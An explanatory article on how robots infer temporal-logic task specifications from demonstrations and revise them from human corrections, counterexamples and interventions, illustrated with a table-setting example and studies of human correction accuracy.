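# Revising inferred temporal specifications from human corrections and counterexamples

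## What is an inferred temporal specification, and why does it need revising?

A temporal specification is a rule about what a system must do, what it must never do, and in which order. For a robot that sets a table, "put the plate down before the bowl" is one. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages whose formulas are either true or false of a given run of the system, so software can check a run against the rule or plan one that obeys it. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes formulas that people write, directly or through a tool that translates from English, from formulas that a program learns from examples of good and possibly bad behaviour. The learned formulas are called inferred specifications. An inferred specification is a guess, often based on very few examples, and its mistakes tend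 to go unnoticed until the robot does something that no example covered.

Two parties take part. The teacher is the person who demonstrates, judges or corrects. The learner is the program that infers the formula.

### Traces and operators

Suppose a robot has a plate, a bowl and a fork to place. It places one object at a time and then stops. The teacher wants the robot to place the bowl, but not before the plate. The fork is optional. This example is adapted from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020).

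The learner works with propositions, yes-or-no facts about one time step, rather than camera images or joint angles. Here *plate* is true at a step if the robot places the plate at that step, and *bowl* and *fork* work the same way. In the original example, a proposition means that an object is already in its place, so it stays true afterwards. A trace lists, in order, the propositions that are true at each step of one run. The run "plate, then bowl" has the trace {plate};{bowl}, and "bowl only" has {bowl}.

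Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for order and timing to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if-then). Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for programs that may run forever, so its standard form reads infinite traces. Setting a table ends. The version for finite traces goes by the name LTLf, and De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give its exact clauses:

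| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ is true at this step and at every later one | G ¬fork: the robot never places the fork |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at this step or at some later one | F bowl: the robot places the bowl at some point |
| X φ (next) | there is a next step, and φ is true there | X bowl: the robot places the bowl at the next step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at this step or a later one, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬bowl U plate: the robot places the plate, and no bowl before it |

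A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The teacher's rule is then

F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate).

The formula needs both clauses. A robot that places the plate and stops satisfies the until clause alone, and a robot that places only the bowl satisfies F bowl alone. Until also requires its right-hand side to become true at some point, so ¬bowl U plate is false on {bowl}, where the plate is never placed.

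At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for a proof checker, calls this operator the strong next and also defines a weak next, which is true at the last step. On the run {bowl};{plate}, for example, the rule G(plate → X bowl) is false with the strong next and true with the weak one. Some formulas also change meaning between infinite and finite runs. G F bowl means that the bowl goes down infinitely often on an infinite run, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that a formula of this form constrains only the last step of a finite run.

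Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same ideas to real-valued signals with explicit time bounds, as in "the gripper stays below 0.2 metres per second for the first five seconds". An STL learner therefore has to infer thresholds and time bounds as well as the structure of the formula.

### What demonstrations leave open

A demonstration is an execution that the teacher supplies and that the learner takes as acceptable. Suppose the teacher gives one, "plate, then bowl". Each of these three formulas fits it:

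| Formula | plate, then bowl | bowl only | fork, plate, bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| F bowl | true | true | true |
| F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) | true | false | true |
| F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) ∧ G ¬fork | true | false | false |

The teacher means the middle row, but nothing in the demonstration favours it. Many more than three formulas also fit the demonstration. The most permissive is *true*, which allows anything. The most restrictive is plate ∧ X(bowl ∧ ¬X true), where ¬X true marks the last step. It requires the plate first, the bowl second and then nothing more, so it forbids every variation on what the teacher happened to do.

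More demonstrations can rule out formulas that are too strict, but not those that are too permissive. A demonstration of "fork, plate, bowl" would refute the third formula. But F bowl and *true* both hold on every run the teacher would accept, so no number of demonstrations can refute them. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call the task ill-posed for this reason. They trace the difficulty to E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that positive examples alone cannot identify certain classes of formal model exactly, including LTLf formulas.

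A learner that sees only demonstrations therefore needs its own preference among formulas. Preferring short formulas yields *true*, while preferring strict ones yields a rule that permits only the examples. Roy and colleagues combine the two: they limit the formula's size and, among the formulas within that limit that fit the examples, look for one such that no other permits strictly less. This makes the problem well defined, but the size limit then partly determines the result, which evidence ought to determine. In the table example, a limit of eight symbols already admits the rule that forbids all variation.

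In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) instead assume that people demonstrate a task fairly efficiently. If so, the plate in the demonstration is evidence that the task needs one, because fetching an unnecessary plate would waste effort. But if the teacher puts out a plate from habit, the robot will learn a requirement that does not exist.

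Bayesian learners, which give each candidate formula a probability, often favour strict formulas too. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) counted the ordering constraints that their learner inferred but the true task lacked. They noted that these "extra" orders over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour. A robot that must place the plate before the bowl, when either order is allowed, will still set the table correctly, but it will be stuck if someone is still washing the plate.

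The 2020 study by Shah and colleagues tests this problem most directly. In simulation, one learner received only demonstrations, while another received two demonstrations and then the teacher's verdicts on runs that the learner itself chose. Both learners received the same total number of runs. The researchers repeated the comparison on 200 randomly drawn tasks for each number of verdicts from one to six. Both learners ended up about equally confident, but the demonstration-only learner's formulas had less in common with the true one. The researchers tentatively suggest that several identical demonstrations concentrate probability on an overly strict formula that happens to fit them all. More demonstrations do not reliably reduce uncertainty either. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* came with a set of 71 dinner-table demonstrations, and *Planning With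 Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) reused the probabilities learned from it at various training sizes. Those learned from 30 demonstrations left the most uncertainty about the true rule.

The obvious remedy is to show the robot bad runs as well. Chou and colleagues object that this can be unsafe, since it may mean asking someone to drop a fragile object or drive an arm into an obstacle. That objection is weaker for table setting, where mistakes harm nobody. A more common problem is that the teacher does not know which bad run the learner needs to see. Someone who has never doubted that a bowl goes with a plate will not think to demonstrate a bowl without one.

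### Corrections and the revision problem

A robot that acts on its formula removes that trouble, because it exposes its own mistakes. Say the learner currently holds F bowl. The formula it currently holds is its hypothesis. The robot places the bowl and stops, since a plate would be wasted effort, and the teacher rejects the run. Such a verdict on a trace, accepted or rejected, is a label. A demonstration amounts to a trace with the label "accepted". (Usage varies: Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, speak of positive and negative demonstrations.)

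A formula is consistent if it is true on every trace the teacher accepted and false on every trace the teacher rejected. A counterexample is a labelled trace that the hypothesis misclassifies. The trace {bowl} with the label "rejected" is a counterexample to both F bowl and *true*. Accepted demonstrations alone could never rule out *true*, because it holds on every trace.

"Correction" is a broader term than "counterexample". It covers any input from the teacher indicating that the robot's behaviour or its formula is wrong, such as a hand on the robot's arm, a rejected run, or a remark like "plate first". For physical corrections, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, distinguish what the robot had done before the person stepped in, what it was planning to do next, and what the person did instead. Not every correction contains a counterexample.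 If the robot drops the plate while trying to place it, the teacher will step in, but the formula may be correct.

The revision problem is to produce a new hypothesis from the current one, the earlier evidence and one new correction. The new hypothesis should at least be consistent with the old labels and the new label, provided that the learner's class of formulas contains such a formula.

Consistency is a weak demand, though, and Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, show how to meet it trivially. For each pair of an accepted and a rejected trace, their construction records the first place where the two differ, then joins these observations into one long formula. The result fits all the labels but is no use for judging new runs, which is why people usually ask for the smallest consistent formula. In the table example, with "plate, then bowl" accepted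 and "bowl only" rejected, that formula is just *plate*, which, read at the first step, means that the robot starts with the plate. This is too loose, because it permits a plate with no bowl, which the teacher would reject. It is also too strict, because it forbids starting with the fork, which the teacher would allow. The first revision therefore repairs one mistake and introduces two others, and finding them will take further labels.

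Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, give an example in which revision is easier. A robot empties office wastebins into a container. From one good run and one bad run, the learner infers that the robot must visit the office and later the container. The learner then receives two more bad runs, which visit both places in the right order but pass through a wet area. The old formula is true on these runs, so it must be replaced. It was incomplete rather than mistaken, so a suitable replacement keeps the ordering clause and just adds G ¬wet.

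Revision takes the old formula as an input, although a learner that stores every labelled trace could discard it and search from scratch, as some do. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, object that restarting after each label is wasteful. Their learner keeps the version space, meaning every formula in a chosen class that is consistent with the labels so far, and removes the formulas that a new label refutes. Arguably, another reason to keep the old formula is that the teacher may have read, approved or even written parts of it, which the stored traces don't record.

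### Where the problem came from

Software engineers encountered a version of this problem first. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodik and Larus, 2002) assumed that a working program is debugged well enough to give strong hints of the rules it should follow. Its tool observed running programs and summarised the frequent patterns as state machines, which a programmer could then examine and refine. Revision was part of the method from the start, but an expert did it by hand. Because the observed runs could contain bugs, the tool relied on what programs commonly do, as the project page *Specification Mining* explains. A robot that has seen only two demonstrations has too few examples to identify common behaviour this way.

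The exchange between learner and teacher comes from the theory of query learning, which Dana Angluin developed in the 1980s for finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several kinds of question that a learner can ask a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string belongs to the target language. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its whole hypothesis is right, and if not, the teacher supplies a string that the hypothesis and the target classify differently. The term "counterexample" comes from this query. A person who gives a verdict on a robot's run is answering a membership query. Equivalence queries work poorly in this setting because the teacher has to judge a formula, and Roy and Huang leave them out because non-experts, in their view, cannot be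 expected to do so.

In robotics, much of the earlier work on learning from demonstration inferred a numerical reward for the robot to maximise. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, instead inferred yes-or-no rules about whole runs, partly because such rules combine in well-defined ways. In 2018, Shah and colleagues applied this kind of inference to setting a dinner table, still using only accepted runs. In 2020, Shah and colleagues added labels from the teacher. After the demonstrations, the robot performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain and asks the teacher to label it. For example, if the robot is unsure whether the plate has to be placed before the bowl, it places the bowl on its own.

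## What evidence does a correction contain?

Wang and Fitzgerald distinguish three pieces of behaviour that a learner has after a teacher interrupts a robot: what the robot had already done (u), what it planned to do next but never did (v), and what the teacher did instead (w). Here the pieces are traces rather than arm movements. The trace uv (u followed by v) is the run the robot would have produced if left alone, and uw is the run that took place.

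Suppose the learner's current specification is F bowl, and the robot plans to place the fork and then the bowl. It places the fork, but as it reaches for the bowl, the teacher stops its arm, puts a plate on the table and puts the bowl on the plate. So u is {fork}, v is {bowl} and w is {plate};{bowl}.

The teacher did all this without a word, and the learner has to decide what it meant. At least six readings are possible, and each makes a different demand on the new formula φ. The last column of the table applies that demand to the three formulas that fitted the demonstration "plate, then bowl":

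- loose: F bowl
- right: F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), which is the teacher's rule
- strict: F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) ∧ G ¬fork

| Reading | Demand on φ | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher rejects the planned run | φ is false on uv | loose |
| The teacher rejects what the robot did, as a finished run | φ is false on u | none of the three |
| Nothing can save the run after u | φ is false on u and on every continuation of u | loose and right |
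| The teacher accepts the rescued run | φ is true on uw | strict |
| The teacher merely prefers uw to uv | φ is not both true on uv and false on uw | none of the three |
| The teacher is adding a requirement ψ | φ is the old formula ∧ ψ | depends on ψ |

The same evidence leads to different rules depending on how the learner interprets it. If the learner takes uv as rejected and uw as accepted, only the teacher's rule remains. If it instead decides that no continuation after the fork could make the run acceptable, it discards the teacher's rule and keeps the candidate that forbids forks.

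The preference reading is the cautious one. It excludes exactly the formulas that "uv rejected" and "uw accepted" would both exclude, such as F bowl ∧ G ¬plate, which requires a bowl and forbids plates. This rules out very little, but the reading remains true when the teacher's correction is only a stopgap. Wang and Fitzgerald adopt it for this reason. They assume that the corrected movement is more acceptable than the planned one, but not that it is what the person ideally wanted.

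Adding a requirement ψ can only tighten a formula, because old ∧ ψ is false on every run where the old formula was false. This works when the teacher says "plate first", which supplies ψ directly. It does not help when the learner holds the strict candidate and the teacher is annoyed that the robot never lays a fork.

### Readings that contradict each other

The standard term for the third reading is a bad prefix, which Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* as a finite sequence that no infinite continuation can turn into an acceptable one. For runs that end, the definition uses finite continuations instead, including the empty one. Any extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so if u is bad, uw must be unacceptable. If a learner marks u as a bad prefix and uw as accepted, the two labels contradict each other and no formula in any class will fit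 them. If the teacher can still complete the task acceptably after u, then u was not a bad prefix.

Some rescues are less clear. Suppose the robot puts the bowl on the table, and the teacher lifts it off, lays the plate and puts the bowl back. With only the three placing propositions, the trace is {bowl};{plate};{bowl}, which violates the rule F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate). The teacher may care only how the table looks at the end, in which case the rule needs changing. Or the teacher may consider the run a failure and have fixed the table because they still want the plate under the bowl. The trace doesn't show which is true, and only the preference reading is safe in both cases.

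Teachers also step in early. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes people intervening when they believe the robot is failing or will fail. If the teacher catches the arm on its way to the bowl, before anything is on the table, u is empty and contains no violation. If the learner treated u as a bad prefix, it would have to reject every run, including the demonstration, because every run starts with the empty prefix. The learner can correctly reject u as a finished run, but it would learn only that an empty table is not a set table.

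The useful trace is uv, the bowl on its own, where u is what the robot did before the correction and v is what it would have done next. Since uv never happened, the learner has to take v from the robot's plan, which the teacher has not seen. If the arm was only moving the bowl aside to reach the plate, then v is {plate};{bowl}, and the learner marks the run that the teacher demonstrated as rejected. A label on uv is therefore only as reliable as the teacher's guess about what the robot was going to do.

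Shah and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their 2020 user study by recording each participant's label only after the robot had completed the task, so participants had watched every trace they rejected. This method requires letting the robot finish its mistakes, which is usually acceptable when it is handling crockery.

### Violations that have a moment, and violations that do not

Whether a bad prefix exists at all depends on the kind of requirement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalised a distinction that Leslie Lamport had introduced informally. A safety requirement prohibits something. If a run σ breaks it, some finite beginning of σ already makes the breach irreparable:

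σ violates P ⇒ there is a finite prefix α of σ such that αβ violates P for every continuation β.

"Never place the fork" is of this type, and the violation occurs when the fork goes down. A liveness requirement is that something eventually happens, and its definition is close to the reverse: for every finite α there is some β such that αβ satisfies P. F bowl is such a requirement. However long the robot has gone without placing the bowl, it can still do so, and a run violates F bowl only if it ends before the robot places the bowl.

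Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. Their method splits ¬bowl U plate into the safety property that no bowl comes before the plate and the liveness property that a plate comes at some point. The teacher's rule therefore contains one prohibition and two eventualities. In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi call a property counterable if it has at least one bad prefix, even if some violations don't produce one. Placing the bowl first is a bad prefix for the teacher's rule. Placing the plate and then idling is not a bad prefix, although it becomes a violation if the robot stops there.

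In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues track which of four states a formula is in during a finite run. The formula is either true or false so far, and the rest of the run either can or cannot change that. To find the formula's state, they translate it into an automaton and check whether accepting and non-accepting states are still reachable from the automaton's current state. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) uses the same four states for rules that also contain arithmetic. The four states apply to the table example as follows.

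| Run so far | F bowl | no bowl before the plate | F plate | whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | false for now | true for now | false for now | false for now |
| fork, bowl | true for good | false for good | false for now | false for good |
| fork, plate | false for now | true for good | true for good | false for now |
| fork, plate, bowl | true for good | true for good | true for good | true for good |

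"False for good" is the finite-run version of a bad prefix. When the run ends, "false for now" becomes an ordinary violation, so the learner needs to know whether the robot had finished or somebody stopped it. In the first row, F bowl and F plate are false only because the bowl and the plate have not arrived yet. If the learner treats an interrupted u as a finished run, it attributes the missing steps to the robot rather than to the teacher's interruption.

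*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) points out that a finite prefix can confirm some properties that no finite prefix can refute. F bowl is one example, because once the bowl is down, the property holds however the run continues. A prefix that confirms a property in this way is called a good prefix, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that every satisfiable "guarantee" property, such as F bowl, has one. G ¬fork has no good prefix while the robot can still reach a fork.

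A stop in mid-run can be evidence that the robot has broken a prohibition or is about to, but it cannot show that an eventuality has failed. To show that, the teacher has to let the robot finish and reject the result. An eventuality with a time bound, as in STL, however, behaves like a safety requirement, because a task such as "place the bowl within sixty seconds" has a definite moment of failure.

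Teachers often do not intervene at the moment of violation. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that people tend to take over after a stretch without progress rather than after a single bad step, and *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices take over earlier than experienced users.

### Which requirement failed?

Even a clean rejection of a finished run leaves a question open. If the formula is a conjunction of n requirements, it is true only when all n hold. There are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and all but one of them make the conjunction false, so a rejection is compatible with 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of failed requirements. This is the blame problem. With the three requirements of the strict candidate there are seven, and a robot at the table can produce every one:

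| Finished run | F bowl | ¬bowl U plate | G ¬fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate | fails | holds | holds |
| bowl | holds | fails | holds |
| fork, plate, bowl | holds | holds | fails |
| nothing placed | fails | fails | holds |
| fork, plate | fails | holds | fails |
| fork, bowl | holds | fails | fails |
| fork | fails | fails | fails |

If each of n requirements is either met or violated, there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and all but one are failures. With ten requirements, there are 1,023 ways to fail. Shah and colleagues use this count in their learner and, without other information, treat all 2ⁿ outcomes as equally likely. For n = 3, an acceptance then carries three bits of information and a rejection about 0.19.

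A learner that has watched the run knows more than this suggests, because it can evaluate each requirement and see which row it is in. But it cannot see which of the failed requirements the teacher actually holds. Two candidates fail on the rejected run "fork, bowl", so the teacher may want the plate first, or no fork, or both. If the rejected run is "fork" alone, all three candidates fail and the learner is back to seven possibilities. The true one is that the teacher cares about the bowl and the plate and has no view on the fork. A single rejected run identifies the teacher's complaint only if it breaks just one candidate, as "bowl" does, and the real complaint is among the candidates.

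An acceptance is much more decisive because it rules out every candidate that fails on the accepted run. This is why the teacher's replacement w matters so much in the opening example. The planned run "fork, bowl" left two possible faults, the fork and the missing plate. The corrected run "fork, plate, bowl" also contains the fork, so if the teacher accepts it, only the missing plate remains as a possible fault.

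The same problem turns up in constraint acquisition, where a program learns the rules of a timetable or a puzzle by asking a person about examples. In *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2020) solve it by having the program ask about parts of the rejected example. In their illustration, the user rejects the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which breaks two hidden rules: the first number must equal the fifth, and the second plus the third must not equal the fourth. The program then asks whether various subsets of the numbers are acceptable on their own, and four questions narrow the fault to the second, third and fourth numbers. In general, the number of questions needed to find one broken rule grows with the logarithm of the size of the example.

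The search stops after finding one broken rule, so finding the other requires a later example. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) describes a different program, MultiAcq, which looks for all the broken rules after a single "no" by removing one variable at a time.

Neither method carries over directly to runs. A person can judge the filled slots of a half-filled timetable on their own, because the empty slots break no rule. Leaving the plate out of a run, however, produces a different run, which may be wrong because the plate is missing. Cutting a run short works better, provided that the teacher judges only whether something has already gone wrong. Bessiere and colleagues specify that a "yes" in that case means the part breaks no rule, which does not guarantee that it can be completed.

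That caveat matters for temporal rules because a run can reach a point where it can no longer satisfy all the requirements together, even though it could still satisfy each one separately. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a ticket office with two rules: a customer who pays must later get a ticket, and no customer may both get a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels before getting a ticket. If the office never issues the ticket, the first rule fails, and if it does, the second fails. A teacher who objects when the customer cancels is right to object, even though no single requirement has failed yet.

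Teachers who give more detail make this easier. Bessiere and colleagues note that a user might identify the variables at fault, name the broken rule, or list every broken rule, and that each answer lets their program skip some or all of the search.

### What published systems assume

Learners of temporal formulas, such as Shah and colleagues' system, have mostly avoided interrupted runs. A teacher's rejection of a finished run amounts to the "uv rejected" reading, with v carried out and no w. This reading assumes the least about the teacher, but it discards the rescue, which helps most in assigning blame.

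Most other interpretations of corrections come from research on numerical rewards. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that earlier systems treat a correction as either a new demonstration or a preference. Zhang and Dragan, for example, treat a local correction as part of a demonstration and extrapolate the full movement the person intended, which is a strong version of "uw accepted". Jain and colleagues treat each correction as a small improvement on the last attempt. Mehta and Losey compare the corrected segment with slight variations of itself, so they need no assumption about how the person judged the robot's plan.

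*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) turns the teacher's feedback, including periods without intervention, into constraints on the learner's estimate of how good each action is. The system learned to avoid collisions in a driving task from about a minute of expert control. In logical terms, the absence of an intervention suggests that u was not yet a bad prefix, though the teacher may not have been paying attention.

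Wang and Fitzgerald tested how much each piece of a correction contributes, using 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. They trained models on different preferences and measured the error in each model's estimate of the person's goal, where zero is perfect. Comparing w with v as two whole movements gave an error of 0.70, while comparing them point by point gave 0.07. A model that used only u, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, scored 0.16. The part before the intervention is therefore informative even when it contains no violation. A yes-or-no formula has no obvious way to express "getting worse", and a formula learner that keeps only labels will lose that information.

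INPRO2, a system that lets therapists teach board exercises to a robot, uses a narrower kind of evidence. *User Interactions and Negative Examples to Improve the Learning of Semantic Rules*, by Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues, defines a negative example as a forbidden transition, meaning a pair of board positions with no legal move from one to the other. In one exercise, odd numbers may move only horizontally and even numbers only vertically, one cell at a time. After a few demonstrated moves, INPRO2 had merged the two rules into one that allowed any piece to go to any empty cell. When it found that this rule allowed a shortcut to the goal, it queried the teacher, who said the shortcut was illegal. INPRO2 then split the merged rule back into the original two. It learned the exercise from two demonstrated runs and that one negative example. In simulation, it could not learn three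 of the four exercises without negative examples.

A forbidden transition identifies the faulty step in a run without ruling out the other steps. In the table example, the teacher would forbid going from "no plate, no bowl" to "bowl, no plate". This works only if the current state records everything relevant about the past, which it does here if the robot can see whether a plate is already there. A rule that depends on something no longer visible, such as whether the robot has washed the bowl, needs an extra proposition. Forbidding moves between board positions also cannot express that something is missing at the end, so INPRO2 learns when an exercise is complete from the final position of each demonstrated run.

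## How reliably do people correct a robot?

When a teacher stops a robot in mid-movement, the label on the planned run depends on a guess about where the robot was heading. Checking such guesses requires knowing what the robot would have done if nobody had stopped it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ensured this by scripting every movement in advance. Most of the evidence comes from their study and two later ones from the same laboratory. All three are about where a robot should put an object, or how good its movement seems to the person watching. None of them infers a temporal formula, so they are relevant to formula learning only for what they show about when and how people step in.

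### Missed and unnecessary corrections

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials. In each trial the arm picked up a coloured shape and had to put it in the hole of the same colour. The participant could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. The robot's plan would succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants (the "competent" robot) and in 25% for the other half. Half of the planned failures aimed at a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes. The researchers also varied legibility, meaning how early an onlooker can tell where the arm is going. They told participants that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them more money. In fact it learned nothing, and everyone got the full bonus.

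The researchers reported a mean missed-correction rate of 2.8% for the competent robot and 11.3% for the less competent one. They had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a competent robot and so let more of its failures through. The mean unnecessary-correction rate was 9.8% for the competent robot and 2.0% for the less competent one. Legibility made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

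It is unclear what these percentages are of, because the definitions Wang and colleagues give do not fit their own counts. They define the missed-correction rate as the share of planned failures that the participant did not correct, and the unnecessary-correction rate as the share of planned successes that the participant corrected. With 1,920 trials per robot, those definitions imply about 608 corrections of the competent robot and about 1,287 of the less competent one, but the counts in the paper's appendix are 539 and 1,411.

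The numbers fit much better if the rates and their definitions got mixed up. On that reading, 2.8% and 11.3% are the shares of *uncorrected* trials that were planned failures, and 9.8% and 2.0% are the shares of *corrected* trials that were planned successes. The paper also gives "false omission" rates of 7.1% and 4.1%, which would then be the shares of failures that people missed. Starting from those two rates and the counts, the rest follows by arithmetic:

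| | Competent robot | Less competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 480 | 1,440 |
| Corrected trials | 539 | 1,411 |
| Failures that people missed | 34 (7.1%) | 59 (4.1%) |
| Successes that people corrected | 93 (6.5%) | 30 (6.3%) |
| Share of corrections that were unnecessary | 17% | 2.1% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures | 2.5% | 11.6% |

The last two rows should match the published 9.8% and 2.0%, and 2.8% and 11.3%. Three of the four come close, but the other is 17% where the published figure is 9.8%. The published figure is an average over people, and a few participants who interrupted constantly would push the share over all trials above it. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference between the robots in their fourth rate, which fits these rows if that rate is really the share of successes that people corrected.

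This reconstruction could be wrong. If it is right, people missed somewhat more of the competent robot's failures than of the other robot's, as the researchers had first expected, and they interrupted good movements by both robots about equally often. Even if it is wrong, people corrected the competent robot in 539 trials and only 480 of its trials would have failed, so at least 59 of the corrections (11%) were unnecessary.

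### How often an intervention marks a real failure

In the reconstructed figures, people interrupt good movements at nearly the same rate for both robots, but the share of corrections that are unnecessary differs about eightfold. This is because a robot that rarely fails makes many more good movements that people can interrupt.

A small example from the table shows the size of the effect. Suppose one robot has a nearly correct formula and would break the teacher's rule in 5% of its runs. Another still holds F bowl and would break the rule in 60%. Each performs 1,000 runs. Assume that:

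- every run, left alone, would either clearly satisfy the rule or clearly break it;
- the teacher stops 94% of the runs that would break it and 6% of the runs that would not;
- these two rates are the same for both robots and do not change over time;
- the teacher stops a run at most once.

| | Robot that fails in 5% of runs | Robot that fails in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs that the teacher stops | 47 of 50 | 564 of 600 |
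| Good runs that the teacher stops | 57 of 950 | 24 of 400 |
| Share of stops that mark a real failure | 45% | 96% |
| Share of unstopped runs that are failures | 0.3% | 9% |

In general, if the robot fails in a fraction f of its runs, and the teacher stops a fraction h of the failing runs and a fraction a of the good ones, the share of stops that mark a real failure is

f·h / (f·h + (1 − f)·a).

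So a teacher's stops become less reliable evidence as the learner's formula improves, even if the teacher behaves exactly as before. Early on, the learner can trust almost every stop. Once the formula is nearly right, more than half of the stops in this example are false alarms, and a learner that treats each one as a rejection will start to make a good formula worse.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the teacher's rates stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in earlier when the robot was competent. When the robot moved legibly, people stepped in with 16% of the planned path remaining if it was competent and 4% if it was less competent. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a less competent one the benefit of the doubt. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) assume the reverse in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed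 Interventions*, that as a robot improves, its supervisors trust it to recover from small errors and step in later.

Experience with the robot also affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices took over earlier than the other operators, who gave the robot time to free itself. All 27 operators watched the same recorded runs, so differences in the robot's behaviour cannot explain this result.

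### What the timing of a correction reveals

If people step in for a reason, the moment they choose may say something about what they want. Wang and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study of correction timing, using 3,585 corrections from the same shape-sorting task. (They report 120 participants and credit the data to the 2025 study, whose own text reports 60.)

For each step of the robot's planned movement, their timing model predicts how likely the person is to have stepped in by then. It uses seven features of the movement, including how directly the arm heads for the goal, how legible its motion is and how efficient its path is. It predicted interventions better than a model that used only efficiency, which much earlier work uses to explain them. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions in most comparisons. The researchers infer that people pay more attention to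 the direction and efficiency of a movement than to how far it has left to go.

To infer the goal, they apply Bayes' rule. For each candidate position g, they ask how likely the person would have been to step in at time t, given the planned path ξ, if g were the right place:

P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ).

If the arm turns away from the red hole and a person immediately grabs the arm, the red hole is more likely to be the goal. The researchers combined this estimate from timing with where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first pushed it. For corrections that began within the first 90% of the movement, the combination located the goal better than timing or position alone. A robot could therefore start helping before the person had finished correcting it. When the researchers included corrections that began later, the combination did worse than position alone.

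Timing also did not make the final estimate more precise. The researchers wanted to learn exactly which positions let a shape drop into its hole, and the place where the person let go already gave them nearly all the information they needed. They suggest that timing might add more in tasks with several constraints. An ordering rule such as "plate before bowl" may be one such case, since where the teacher puts the plate does not reveal the order, but none of these studies tested one.

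Wang and Fitzgerald kept only the corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned movement, which left 876 from the same 120 people. That is about a quarter of the corrections in the timing study, which suggests that most people waited until the robot had almost finished.

They turned the behaviour before and after each intervention into preferences and used these to learn a value function, which scores how good each moment of the movement seems to the person. Comparing the correction point by point with the abandoned plan worked best for inferring the goal, but the behaviour before the intervention was more useful for predicting how many seconds remained before the person would step in. On this second task, a model that assumes the value falls steadily until the person intervenes was off by 0.94 seconds on average with the best training setting, against 1.18 seconds for the point-by-point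 comparison. A more elaborate model, in which the robot first seems to do well and then gets worse, did worse than the steady-fall model on both tasks.

Combining the steady fall with the point-by-point comparison gave the lowest goal error and nearly the best forecasts, although it did not infer goals significantly better than either part alone. The combined model worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training, which is encouraging for a robot that meets a new teacher. But the training used the true goal of every movement, which a robot inferring an unknown rule does not have, and the researchers have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

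### Treating an intervention as a rejection

An intervention is good evidence of failure only when the robot fails often. A formula learner ignores this if it records every stop as "uv rejected", where uv is the run the robot would have completed. It could instead give a stop less weight as the robot's record improves, use an algorithm that tolerates some wrong labels, or let the robot finish and then ask the teacher to judge the run. Asking the teacher to check the formula is no safer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) found in *STL* that people who used signal temporal logic formulas to validate a robot's behaviour were right only 65% of the time on average.

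The teacher's actions after stepping in are not always an improvement either. In *Q-OIL*, eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated arm, and a separately trained model of the task was used to score each action. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

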